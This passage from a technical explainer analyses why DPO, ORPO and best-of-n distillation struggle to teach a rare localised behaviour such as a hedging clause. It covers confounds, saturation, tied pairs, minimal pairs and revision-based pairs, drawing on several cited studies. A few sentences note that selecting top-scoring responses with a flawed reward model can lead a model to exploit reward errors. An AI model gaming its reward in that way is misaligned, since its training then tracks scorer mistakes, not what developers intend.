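At the first step σ(−m) is 0.5 for every pair, so the average step points along the mean of δ, and any feature that is more common in chosen responses gains weight on that step. Suppose one pair in 43 contains a hedge, always in the chosen response, and the chosen response is friendlier in 60% of pairs and less friendly in the other 40%. The mean difference is 0.023 for hedging and 0.2 for friendliness. The first step gives friendliness almost nine times as much weight as hedging, even though friendliness predicts the label only slightly better than chance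 and a hedge predicts it perfectly wherever it appears.

A mean difference is one of the two mechanisms in the analysis. The other, leakage, arises when spurious differences are correlated with core differences across pairs. With one feature of each kind and small margins, the condition that the average gradient is zero gives a weight on the spurious feature proportional to

$$\mu_s\,\Sigma_{cc} - \Sigma_{sc}\,\mu_c$$

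where μ is the mean of δ for a feature, Σ_cc the mean square of the core difference and Σ_sc the mean product of the two differences. The first term is the mean difference and the second is leakage. A confound with no mean difference can therefore still receive weight, although with the opposite sign to its correlation with the core feature.

The two terms can also cancel. If hedged answers are longer only because a hedge adds words, the fully trained model puts no separate weight on length. The early steps still put weight on length because they depend only on the mean. Removing that weight takes more training, and saturation may already have weakened the gradient by then.

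Both mechanisms come from the distribution of the pairs, so a larger dataset does not remove them. The analysis assumes fixed features, but a real language model's features change as it trains, so the analysis is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size.

### Tied pairs

The remedy in this work adds training pairs on which the confound cannot help. A tie is a pair of responses with the same core features and different spurious ones, and a random choice decides which of them counts as the winner. For hedging, a tie could consist of two equally confident answers, one friendly and one curt. Averaged over the two possible labels, the gradient of a tie with margin m is

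$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)\delta_s$$

Moving against this gradient pushes the margin back towards zero. The gradient is zero when the margin is zero, and it grows with the size of the margin up to a limit. Ties can therefore still change the model at large margins, where ordinary pairs have little effect. If friendliness alone has produced a margin of 4, an ordinary pair has a gradient factor of 0.018, while a tie with the same margin has one of 0.48.

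The model learns nothing from ties on which it is indifferent, so *Selective Tie Learning* looks for the useful ones. One of its methods estimates how much each tie affects the model's reliance on spurious features, which requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature. Another method needs less computation. It trains a model on the original pairs, then picks the ties to which that model gives the largest margins, positive or negative. Moya and colleagues prove that this is the best choice on average if only the margins are known and the spurious differences follow a particular normal distribution.

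They tested both on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, using two tasks in which they controlled the confounds. In the first, the model recommends one of two hotels. The better hotel depends on price, distance, star rating and a random term. Seven other fields, such as the age of the building, correlate positively with quality in the training data and negatively in the test data. In the second task, the safer of two responses is always preferred. In the training data it usually also contains more of a particular emoji, and the test data reverse that correlation. The table shows accuracy on the reversed test data after training with 500 ties.

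| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The emoji result is less encouraging, because a simple confound, a repeated symbol, still misled the model on almost a third of test pairs. In both tasks, a program can also make an exact tie by replacing seven fields or deleting an emoji and changing nothing else. Exact ties are rarely possible in natural text, and the paper leaves open how to build reliable ties for it. A reply under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the original work, concedes that ties cannot improve a model beyond the measure of quality used to construct them. If a developer's check for equal confidence misses some forms of hedging, the ties will penalise those forms too.

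### When one model writes every chosen response

Preference datasets can contain confounds that nobody put there deliberately. A cheap way to build pairs is to take the chosen response from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model of the same family, with no judge. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examined what DPO learns from such data. If the larger model shows some stylistic feature in a share p₁ of its responses and the smaller in a share p₂, guessing the label from that feature alone is correct with probability

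$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_1 - p_2|$$

For example, if the larger model uses bold headings in 90% of its answers and the smaller model uses them in 30%, headings predict the label 80% of the time. If the larger model hedges in 5% of its answers and the smaller model hedges in 1%, hedging predicts the label 52% of the time. The gap can also be larger within one subject than overall, since a model may format mathematics unusually but everything else conventionally.

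The researchers took a dataset in which a judge model had ranked responses from many models, then regenerated the responses to the same prompts using only one pair of models at a time. They trained on both versions with length-normalised DPO. For OLMo2-1B, a small open model, the original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 percentage points, while the single-pair data lowered it by 0.14 on average. Yet the single-pair data produced better training metrics, with higher margins and higher reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher implicit reward. The gap in reward accuracy was about 27%, averaged over the models and settings.

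Length explains part of this. Qwen3-4B wrote a longer response than Qwen3-0.6B to 82% of prompts, with a median difference of 510 characters. But the larger OLMo2 models did not write longer responses than the 1B version, and OLMo2 pairs also trained poorly. Curci and colleagues therefore gave a simple classifier only formatting features, such as bold text and hash signs, from answers to school mathematics problems. For two pairs of generators, the classifier separated chosen from rejected responses with an area under the ROC curve of 83% and 100%, where 50% is chance.

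The researchers did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain, so the evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect. High reward accuracy could also partly reflect cleaner labels, since a judge's rankings are noisier than a rule that always prefers the larger model's response. Their most direct test drew responses from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, which should make any one model's style a weaker clue to the label. The average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma2-2B and from 0.55 to 1.45 for Qwen2-1.5B. A third model improved less, and a fourth did not improve. All four remained well below their results with judged data, so generator style is probably one cause among several.

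A developer could easily create the same problem for hedging by asking one model for careful answers and another for overconfident ones. The most direct remedy is to use minimal pairs, in which the two responses differ only in the behaviour.

### When style drowns out facts

Facts are often localised behaviours, since a right answer and a wrong one may differ only in a single name or date. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) studied models that had recently learned new facts from further training on text but did not always retrieve them. A natural fix is to use the reference answer to a question as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one, but many of the rejected answers were correct. About two thirds of them agreed with the facts on QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long stories, and 85% did on AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time.

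In those pairs, the two responses differed only in style. The chosen responses shared a template and the rejected ones shared the model's manner of writing, so style consistently separated chosen from rejected responses in nearly every pair, while facts separated them in a minority. DPO then lowered the probability of correct statements because of how the model had phrased them.

Yamamoto and Kawahara's method reverses the label of the style-only pairs and gives them a weight that makes the style signals cancel. If a share p of the pairs contains a factual error, the weight is

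$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

When p is one third, w is one half. For every three pairs, one pushes the model towards the chosen style with weight 1, and two push against it with weight one half each. The style effects cancel, but the factual difference remains because it exists only in the first pair. At the start of training, the cancellation is exact on average if style differs in the same way in every pair. It becomes approximate as the model changes.

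| Training after the model absorbed the new facts | QuALITY accuracy | AToKE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| Standard DPO | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

The QuALITY figures are for the best checkpoint of each run, and the standard DPO result uses the settings of the original DPO paper. With lower learning rates and filtered pairs, standard DPO recovered to roughly the score of the model without preference training, but never rose more than 0.6 points above it. Longer training lowered scores under both methods. At the higher learning rate, each finished about 6 points below its best checkpoint.

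The AToKE results come from a single random seed, though two other model families showed the same ordering. The method also penalises making correct answers less likely, so it differs from standard DPO in more than the labels. When the style-only pairs were dropped instead of reversed, QuALITY accuracy fell to 55.8%. This fits the log-linear analysis, because the remaining pairs still differ in both style and fact, and no reversed pairs counteract the preference for style.

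### Early tokens and length

Position can also serve as a shortcut. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the later parts of both responses in several preference datasets and trained on the rest. For DPO, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Part of each response kept | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 21.5% |
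| All | 24.9% |
| First 50% | 25.2% |
| First 40% | 24.9% |
| First 33% | 23.5% |
| First 25% | 21.1% |

By this measure, training on half of each response worked as well as training on the whole. Separate reward models gave similar results. One trained on the honesty ratings in UltraFeedback predicted the preferred response 87% of the time from full responses, 88% from the first half and 76% from the first tenth. The pattern also appeared in a dataset of responses written by people, so it is not specific to text generated by language models. In a separately trained DPO model, the next-token predictions differed most from the reference model's near the start of a response and much less later on.

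Some of this is expected, because an answer that begins well usually continues well. The experiment still shows how little the usual measurements depend on late tokens. If the hedge always came in the last sentence, training on first halves would remove every example of it, and the win rate might not change. Qi and colleagues did not test a behaviour that appears late in a response, so the experiment does not show that DPO fails to learn one.

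Length is the oldest documented confound in DPO. Park, Rafailov, Ermon and Finn described it in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), they found that DPO's implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on the training data but substantially on responses that the trained model wrote itself. A developer who checked only the preference data would therefore have underestimated the length bias.

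The margin itself can create a bias toward longer responses. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.1 nat. The model has learned nothing that distinguishes the two texts, but the margin has risen by 1.0 because the longer response has more token log-probabilities in its sum.

Park and colleagues added a length term to the margin. Later methods average the log-ratios over each response's tokens or, in SamPO, count an equal number of tokens from both responses. These corrections help with length but leave other confounds in place. Curci and colleagues used a length-normalised loss throughout, and training on the single-pair data still failed. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's QuALITY experiment, SamPO improved on no preference training by 1.1 points, compared with 3.0 for the method that cancelled style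 as a whole. The SamPO-trained model's answers also shrank to two words, which only stated the chosen option. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues more generally that correcting one bias redirects optimisation pressure to others.

Repeated rounds of training can amplify whatever bias remains. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied training in which a model repeatedly generates new responses, receives labels for them and learns from the labelled responses. With each round, the features that dominated the preferences drifted further from those in the original human data. A rare hedge would be at a disadvantage both because of this drift and because the model seldom produces one that could be labelled as preferred.

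### A behaviour that fills the whole response

The cases of style, facts and length can all be explained by many other tokens outweighing the few that carry the behaviour, but one informal experiment, described in an online discussion, does not fit this explanation. The experimenter tried to teach Qwen3-30B, an open model, to talk like a pirate. A smaller Llama model wrote both the chosen responses, in pirate speech, and the rejected ones, in normal English. After DPO training, Qwen3-30B did not talk like a pirate. Longer training, a higher learning rate and a modified DPO loss did not solve the problem.

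Pirate speech runs through the whole response and distinguishes the two responses in every pair. It should be among the easiest behaviours to learn according to the noise calculation for gradient dilution, and almost none of the margin could count as unrelated to the behaviour. A small share of tokens therefore cannot be the only reason DPO fails to teach a behaviour.

Saturation remains a plausible explanation. With 200-word answers and the even shift of the running example, a pirate word that started at a probability of 0.02 would rise to only 0.022 by the time the margin reached 4, and the model would still write normal English. Saturation also fits the finding that lowering β worked best in the experiment. The model then used pirate speech some of the time, but it got worse at ordinary prompts and mathematics, and sometimes produced only a repeated string of brackets and asterisks.

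A second person reproduced the failure on the same model with their own data. They then trained the larger Qwen3-235B, adding an instruction to play a fictional character to every training and test prompt, and it answered like a pirate on about 60% of new prompts. The instruction presumably made pirate speech more likely before training began, so a small shift could be enough to produce it. Because the successful run also used a much larger model, it is unclear how much the prompt and the model's size each contributed.

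## What ORPO and best-of-n distillation do with a rare behaviour

DPO's loss depends only on a comparison between two responses. ORPO and most forms of best-of-n distillation also train the model to imitate good responses token by token. Imitation helps the model learn a short clause, because the gradient for the clause's tokens does not shrink when the rest of the response improves. But a model that imitates its training examples perfectly writes the clause only as often as it appears in those examples.

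### ORPO's two terms

Hong and colleagues define the ORPO loss for one pair as an imitation term plus λ times a ratio term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \bar P(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)$$

$$\log \bar P(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{\bar P(y)}{1-\bar P(y)}$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, so $\bar P$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The imitation term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. The ratio term resembles DPO's loss, but it compares length-averaged odds instead of log-ratios.

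In the running example, the chosen response has a $\bar P$ of 0.54 and odds of 1.18. Suppose the rejected response starts with the same $\bar P$. Raising the log-probability of each of the six wanted tokens by 3.33 nats adds 20 nats in total, or 0.1 nat per token of the response, and so does raising that of each of the other 194 tokens by about 0.10 nat.

| Change to the chosen response | Probability of each wanted token | Probability of each other token | Average $\bar P$ | Ratio loss |
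|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.693 |
| Only the hedge becomes likelier | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.583 |
| Only the other tokens become likelier | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.583 |

The ratio loss is the same whether the model has learned most of the hedge or none of it. Its gradient is just as indiscriminate. Every token of the chosen response gets the factor

$$\frac{\lambda\,\delta}{|y_w|\,(1-\bar P(y_w))}$$

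where δ is 0.5 when the two odds are equal and falls towards 0 as the chosen response pulls ahead. Hong and colleagues write that dividing by $1-\bar P$ amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low, but the factor is in fact larger when the likelihood is high.

Length averaging delays saturation. If each token's log-probability rises by 0.1 nat in the chosen response and falls by 0.1 nat in the rejected one, DPO's gradient factor drops from 0.5 to 0.018 when β is 0.1, while ORPO's δ drops only from 0.5 to 0.39. ORPO's ratio term therefore continues to train the hedge for longer, but it trains all the other tokens equally.

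### What the imitation term adds

The value of the imitation term also falls by 0.1 nat in the last two rows of the table. But its gradient differs, because it has no shared factor that shrinks as the total improves. While "though" has a probability of 0.02, the gradient at that token's logits stays close to its maximum, however well the model predicts the other 199 tokens. The imitation term therefore trains the model on the clause directly, to the extent that the chosen responses contain it.

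To see how far that is, suppose a share q of the chosen responses turn to a hedge at a given point, and the model does so with probability p. The average imitation loss at that point is

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest when p equals q. If 10% of the chosen responses hedge, the ideal imitator hedges 10% of the time.

The ratio term moves this endpoint slightly. Let $q_w$ and $q_l$ be the shares of chosen and rejected responses that hedge, and let $c = \lambda\delta/(1-\bar P)$ be the strength of the ratio term relative to the imitation term. If c is the same for both responses and stays fixed, the two pushes balance at

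$$p = q_w + c\,(q_w - q_l)$$

or at 1 if the formula gives a larger number. With λ at 0.1, c starts at about 0.11 in the running example.

| Assumption about the preference data | Hedging rate, imitation alone | Hedging rate, ORPO with λ at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen response has the hedge in every pair | 100% | 100% |
| The chosen response has it in 60% of pairs, the rejected one in the other 40% | 60% | 62% |
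| One pair in 43 contains the hedge, always in the chosen response | 2.3% | 2.6% |

In the last row, the model hedged in about 1.2% of answers before training. ORPO roughly doubles that rate, but it remains very low. Raising λ to 1 would increase it to about 4.9%. Keeping only the pairs that contain a hedge would increase it to 100%, but the model might then hedge in answers that deserve confidence, unless the developer also adds examples of such answers.

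Hong and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama-2 7B and 0.25 for Phi-2, so most of the training signal on the chosen responses came from imitation. To show why they added the ratio term, they fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen responses from a human preference dataset. The log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose along with those of the chosen ones. When they added the ratio term with λ set to 1, the chosen log-probabilities rose about as much as before, while the rejected ones fell. This result is better than a margin that grows only because rejected responses become less likely. But the curves average over all tokens, so they do not show what happened to any one clause.

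### How selection changes a clause's frequency

In best-of-n distillation, the model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer trains on the highest-scoring answer. In the simplest version, the developer discards the rest, which Gao and colleagues express by giving them a gradient coefficient of zero. Every token of the chosen answer counts equally, whether or not it contributed to the score.

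Consider first a perfect detector, which scores an answer 1 if it contains the hedge and 0 if it does not. Selection fails only when none of the n answers hedges. If the model hedges with probability p, the share of selected answers that hedge is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a base rate of 5%, the chance that at least one of 16 samples is hedged is 56%. With a base rate of 0.1%, it is only 1.6%, which leaves no hedged answer to select on the other 98.4% of prompts. Reaching 50% would take 14 samples per prompt at the higher base rate and 693 at the lower one.

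A general reward model is a much weaker filter. Suppose differences unrelated to hedging give scores a normal distribution, and a hedge adds half a standard deviation. An unhedged answer that is better in other ways will still often beat a hedged one.

| Base rate of the hedge | After selection by a perfect detector, n = 16 | After selection when a hedge adds half a standard deviation, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
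| 5% | 56% | 10% |
| Once in 85 answers | 17% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Selection can also make the behaviour rarer. If the reward model scores hedged responses half a standard deviation lower, a hedging rate of 5% falls to about 2%.

These are the frequencies in the training data, and plain imitation can at best reproduce them. Sampling at a lower temperature may make hedges even rarer, because it shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. If a hedge has a probability of 10% and its only alternative has 90%, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the hedge's probability to 1.2%. Always choosing the most likely token removes the hedge altogether.

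### The divergence budget

Selection moves the distribution of answers away from the base model, and a standard formula limits how far. Suppose every answer has a different score and a tiny probability of its own. Let u be the share of the base model's answers that a given answer beats. It is the best of n with a frequency of

$$n\,u^{n-1}$$

times its frequency under the base model. For n = 16, the factor is almost 16 for the very best answers and about 0.0005 for an answer of median quality. Since no answer can become more than n times as common, no behaviour can either, which is why a base rate of 0.1% cannot rise above 1.6%.

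The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. Among them, the average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is

$$\log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16, this is 1.84 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although several papers had treated it as exact. In their counterexample, a model with two equally likely outputs, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also showed that the formula is close to exact when identical samples are very unlikely, as they are for 200-token answers with distinct scores.

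The divergence splits into a part from the change in how often the hedge appears and a part from changes in everything else about the answers. With the perfect detector and ties broken at random, the divergence is 1.01 nats, all of it from raising the hedge from 5% to 56%. With the general reward model, it is the full 1.84 nats, but only about 0.02 of that comes from raising the hedge from 5% to 10%. The other 99% comes from changes in whatever else earns a high score, such as accuracy, friendliness or length.

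If all 1.84 nats of change went to the hedge, they could raise it from once in 85 answers to more than half, so the limit on total change is not the main obstacle. Selection distributes that change in proportion to what the reward model measures, including its mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns that choosing the top-scoring response can worsen reward hacking when the reward model is flawed.

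Overall quality measures don't reveal the problem. By the reward model's scores, the best of 16 answers beats a single answer from the base model up to 16/17 of the time (94%). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) proved that this is nearly the highest win rate possible for that amount of divergence from the base model. The gap is largest when n is 2, where it is still less than one percentage point. So a model could have close to the best attainable win rate and still hedge in only 10% of its answers.

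### What replaces plain imitation

In theory, fine-tuning on the selected answers is enough to reproduce their distribution, but it worked poorly in two sets of experiments. Gui and colleagues observed only "marginal improvement" over the base model and blamed inefficient use of data. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, found that fine-tuning could not achieve both high rewards and low divergence. Three methods from 2024 replace this fine-tuning but aim at the same best-of-n distribution.

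In BOND, Sessa and colleagues start from an exact expression for how likely best-of-n sampling is to choose each response. From it they derive a reward of approximately log u, where u is the share of base-model responses that the response beats. Best-of-n sampling is the ideal solution to ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward and a penalty of strength 1/(n − 1) on drift from the base model.

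The logarithm makes the reward steep for poor answers and nearly flat for good ones. A hedge worth half a standard deviation adds 0.32 to the reward of a median answer but only 0.035 to the reward of one that already beats 95% of the others. The method therefore mainly teaches the model to avoid bad answers, and leaving a hedge out of an otherwise excellent answer lowers the reward very little.

BOND minimises a weighted average of the forward and backward KL divergences between the model and its target, called the Jeffreys divergence. The forward divergence averages over the target's responses, and minimising it amounts to fine-tuning on the selected answers. The backward divergence averages over the model's own responses, and minimising it amounts to reinforcement learning. If the target hedges 10% of the time and the model never does, this omission adds only 0.105 nats to the backward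 divergence but makes the forward divergence infinite. A model that is trained on the backward divergence alone and cannot match the target exactly can therefore drop the hedge with little increase in loss. Sessa and colleagues found that equal weights reduced both divergences on XSum, a news summarisation task.

J-BOND, a practical version of best-of-n distillation, compares one answer from the model in training with two from an anchor, a slowly updated copy of that model. The answer gets a reward of −log 16, or −2.77, if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. While the model and the anchor are still identical, an ordinary answer gets this penalty a third of the time. A hedge that raises the score by half a standard deviation reduces that to about a fifth. When the penalty applies, it applies equally to all 200 tokens, including any hedge.

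In variational best-of-n, Amini and colleagues minimise only the backward divergence. They estimate u by sampling from the base model before training (200 samples were enough for almost all their prompts), then optimise with PPO. Because n appears only as a constant in the reward, raising it requires no further samples. But the reward can favour a hedge only if the model writes one, so a large n does not solve the problem of a behaviour that almost never appears.

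**BoNBoN.** The method of Gui and colleagues trains on the best and the worst of n answers. One term imitates the best. The other is a squared loss that pushes the difference between the two answers' log-ratios towards the value it would have under exact best-of-n sampling:

$$(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

For n = 8, the target is 18.15 nats. Like DPO's margin, the difference is a sum over tokens, so the model can reach the target without learning the hedge. With 200 tokens in each answer, an even shift of 0.045 nat per token is enough, and this raises each wanted token's probability only from 0.02 to 0.021. The squared loss then has zero gradient for every token. Used alone, it can also lower the probability of both answers, and Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. The imitation term counters this and continues to train the model on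 the hedge wherever the best answer contains one.

| Method | Training responses | Signal for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Best of n | Equal weight for every token of the winner |
| BOND | Best of n and the model's own samples | Equal weight for every token of the winner, and one reward per sample |
| Variational best-of-n | The model's own samples | One reward per sample, which PPO may redistribute |
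| BoNBoN | Best and worst of n | Equal weight for every token of the winner, and one shared factor per pair |

None of the three objectives identifies which tokens contributed to the score. PPO is a partial exception because it normally trains an additional network to predict the final reward from the text so far. If that prediction rises sharply at "though", the word receives extra credit. This only works if the network has been trained on enough hedged answers to learn their value, so rare hedges remain a problem.

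### What the experiments measured

Gui and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogue and summarisation, using eight samples per prompt for the baselines. BoNBoN gave a better trade-off between win rate and side effects than DPO or plain imitation. At similar win rates, DPO and a related method nearly doubled the average response length, but the estimated KL divergence did not reflect this. An estimate that does not reflect such a large change is unlikely to show whether six words have appeared or disappeared.

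Amini and colleagues reached a different ranking. They trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and compared runs by win rate and divergence. Of the runs with the best combinations of the two, half came from variational best-of-n, 42% from DPO and 4% from BoNBoN. When they used average reward instead of win rate, variational best-of-n again supplied half and BoNBoN 7%. Each paper's own method came out ahead, but on different tasks and models, so the ranking remains unsettled. The papers report that plain imitation does worse than its theory suggests.

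BOND has the clearest record of practical use. Sessa and colleagues report that Google used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1 and two related families of open models. On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved higher reward for a given divergence than a standard reinforcement learning method at all four penalty strengths they tried.

These experiments mainly measure rewards, win rates, divergence and length over whole responses. They do not track how often a single clause appears during training. Positive sentiment in a film review can show in almost every sentence, so it is closer to pirate speech than to a hedge. The predicted frequencies for the hedge therefore rest on arithmetic rather than on a direct test.

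The nearest measurement is in ORPO, where Hong and colleagues report results on IFEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether a model followed explicit instructions, some of which concern only a few words. Their two Mistral models followed 61.6% and 66.2% of the instructions under the lenient scoring rule. But IFEval's prompts include the required behaviour, so the benchmark does not test whether training has taught a model to add a hedge when nobody asks for one.

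### Repeated rounds and selection at run time

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of distillation makes a model only as good as best-of-n sampling from the original. A developer can go further by repeating the process with the distilled model as the new base. Sessa and colleagues note that the best of n answers from a best-of-n distribution has the same distribution as the best of n² answers from the original. If each round is exact and n is 16, two rounds are therefore equivalent to choosing the best of 256 answers, and three rounds to choosing the best of 4,096.

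| Rounds | Base rate 0.1%, perfect detector | Once in 85 answers, perfect detector | Base rate 5%, hedge adds half a standard deviation | Limit on divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 17% | 10% | 1.84 nats |
| 2 | 23% | 95% | 16% | 4.55 nats |
| 3 | 98% | Nearly 100% | 23% | 7.32 nats |

With a perfect detector, repeated rounds can make even an extremely rare behaviour common. They help much less with a general reward model, because three rounds only about double the hedge's frequency while using four times the divergence of one round. Most of the additional change again affects other features. Sessa and colleagues caution that a large n eventually leads a model to exploit errors in its reward model. Several rounds amount to a very large n, so the same caution applies to them.

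The table also assumes that each round reproduces the selected distribution exactly. If training loses a few rare hedges in the first round, the second has fewer to select from. *BOND* supports repeated distillation in general with experiments on XSum. Rewards levelled off when the target was the best of 4, 8 or 16 answers from a fixed model, but kept rising when the researchers repeatedly distilled the best of 2 or 4 from an updated one. These experiments measured overall reward, not a rare component of it.

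More recent work also considers keeping the selection step when the model is deployed. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes inference-aware fine-tuning, which trains a model so that the answer chosen from its n attempts is good, even if some of the other attempts are not. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) similarly trains for the highest reward among k attempts. It also cites evidence that reinforcement learning often improves single attempts but reduces diversity, which would leave fewer unusual answers to choose from.

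If a perfect detector picks the final answer from 16 attempts, a model that hedges in 13.4% of its attempts produces a hedged final answer 90% of the time. A developer could therefore stop training well before the model hedges in most of its attempts. With a general reward model, the gain would again be small, because an answer without the hedge would often score higher.

Selection at run time also multiplies the compute needed for every answer by n. Zhu and colleagues considered it impractical because a scorer needs complete candidates, so the system cannot begin to speak while it is still generating an answer, which rules out live voice conversation. They instead distilled the selection with DPO, which brings back the gradient factor shared by every token.

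## Preference pairs that differ only in the behaviour

DPO scales every token's gradient by the same factor, but the developer decides which tokens' gradients remain by choosing where the two answers differ. In a minimal pair, they differ only in the behaviour tokens, or as close to that as the developer can get. The two answers about the shuddering car would be identical except that one ends "though I am only fairly sure" and the other ends "and there is no doubt whatsoever".

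### What a minimal pair changes

A feature can be a confound only if it differs between the two responses. If both answers are equally friendly, equally long and formatted the same way, none of those features predicts the label, and in the log-linear analysis a training step gives them no weight. The gradients of the shared text before the clause about confidence cancel, so only the twelve words of that clause produce the margin.

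With β at 0.1, a margin of 4.0 requires a difference of 40 nats between the two log-ratios. If only the log-probabilities of the twelve words can change, and they all change by the same amount, each has to shift by 3.33 nats. That raises the probability of a wanted token from 0.02 to about 0.56. The table compares this with independently written answers, where the log-probabilities of all 400 tokens can change.

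| Margin | Probability of each wanted token, independent answers | Probability of each wanted token, minimal pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.0205 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.56 |

Six tokens at 0.56 still produce the complete clause only 3% of the time, but this comes from the unrealistic assumption that all six start out equally unlikely. In the more plausible version of the example, the model's real choice is between "though" and "and" at a single position. Suppose "and" starts with a probability of 0.3. Both words follow the same text, so the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1 cancels from the difference between them:

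$$\log \pi(\text{though}) - \log \pi(\text{and}) = z_{\text{though}} - z_{\text{and}}$$

Here z is a word's logit. The gradient of this difference is +1 for the logit of "though", −1 for that of "and" and 0 for every other word. If training moves the two logits equally far in opposite directions and leaves the others unchanged, "though" reaches a probability of 0.26 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.81 at a margin of 1. At a margin of 1, the shared factor σ(−m) is still 0.27, more than half its starting value, so the pair saturates only after the model has learned the behaviour.

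Real networks cannot change each logit independently. If training changed only the logit of "and", a margin of 1 would leave the probability of "though" at 0.029. That probability can even fall while the margin grows, a problem called likelihood displacement.

The arithmetic also assumes that the shared words add nothing to the margin, which is safe only for words before the clause. If the clause opens the answer, training could make each of the 194 shared words after it 0.1 nat likelier in the hedged answer and 0.1 nat less likely in the confident one. This would add 3.88 to the margin without making the model hedge more often. The model would learn such a change slowly, because most of the gradient from identical words cancels, but the loss does not prevent it. A developer can avoid the problem by putting the clause last or by cutting off both responses where the clause ends.

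Pairs that differ in only one clause can still contain confounds within that clause. If every hedge in the dataset begins with "though", the model may just learn to write "though" more often, so the wording needs to vary. If the hedged clause always wins, training favours doubt even on questions with a clear answer. The dataset therefore also needs pairs in which the evidence is conclusive and the confident clause wins, so that the label depends on the question as well as the clause.

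### Editing a response

The simplest way to make two similar responses is to edit one to produce the other. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), which does this, in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. The model in training answers a prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected response. A stronger model then improves that answer with as few changes as possible, and the revision becomes the chosen response. In the experiments, GPT-4-turbo revised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts.

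The resulting pairs were far from minimal, with an average of 1,108 single-character edits between the two responses, compared with 1,258 when a judge chose between two of the model's own answers. The researchers had asked GPT-4-turbo to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together, so a revision could change many things. In the paper's example, the revision corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from 2 to 3 but also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

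Chosen responses in CLAIR come from a stronger model, which could explain any benefit. The researchers therefore built a control dataset in which GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer instead of revising the existing one. They trained on each dataset with DPO and with APO-zero, their own loss, which separately raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The table shows changes in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

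| Chosen response | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision of the model's answer | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| The better of two answers from the model itself | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| A new answer from GPT-4-turbo | −5.00 | −1.70 |

Each figure is optimistic because it is the best of 18 checkpoints. The most informative comparison is between the first and last rows, because GPT-4-turbo supplied the chosen response in both. Revision did better by 5.6 points with DPO and 9.4 with APO-zero, which is good evidence that irrelevant differences do harm. But with DPO, revised pairs did worse than judged pairs, though on a second version of the benchmark the two were nearly level, at +5.05 and +5.20. The large gain in the first row required both the revisions and APO-zero.

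People also create such pairs in the course of their work, whenever they correct a draft from a writing assistant. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, treat the edited text as the chosen response and the draft as the rejected one. They show that these pairs follow the Bradley-Terry model if users' edits satisfy a balance condition:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

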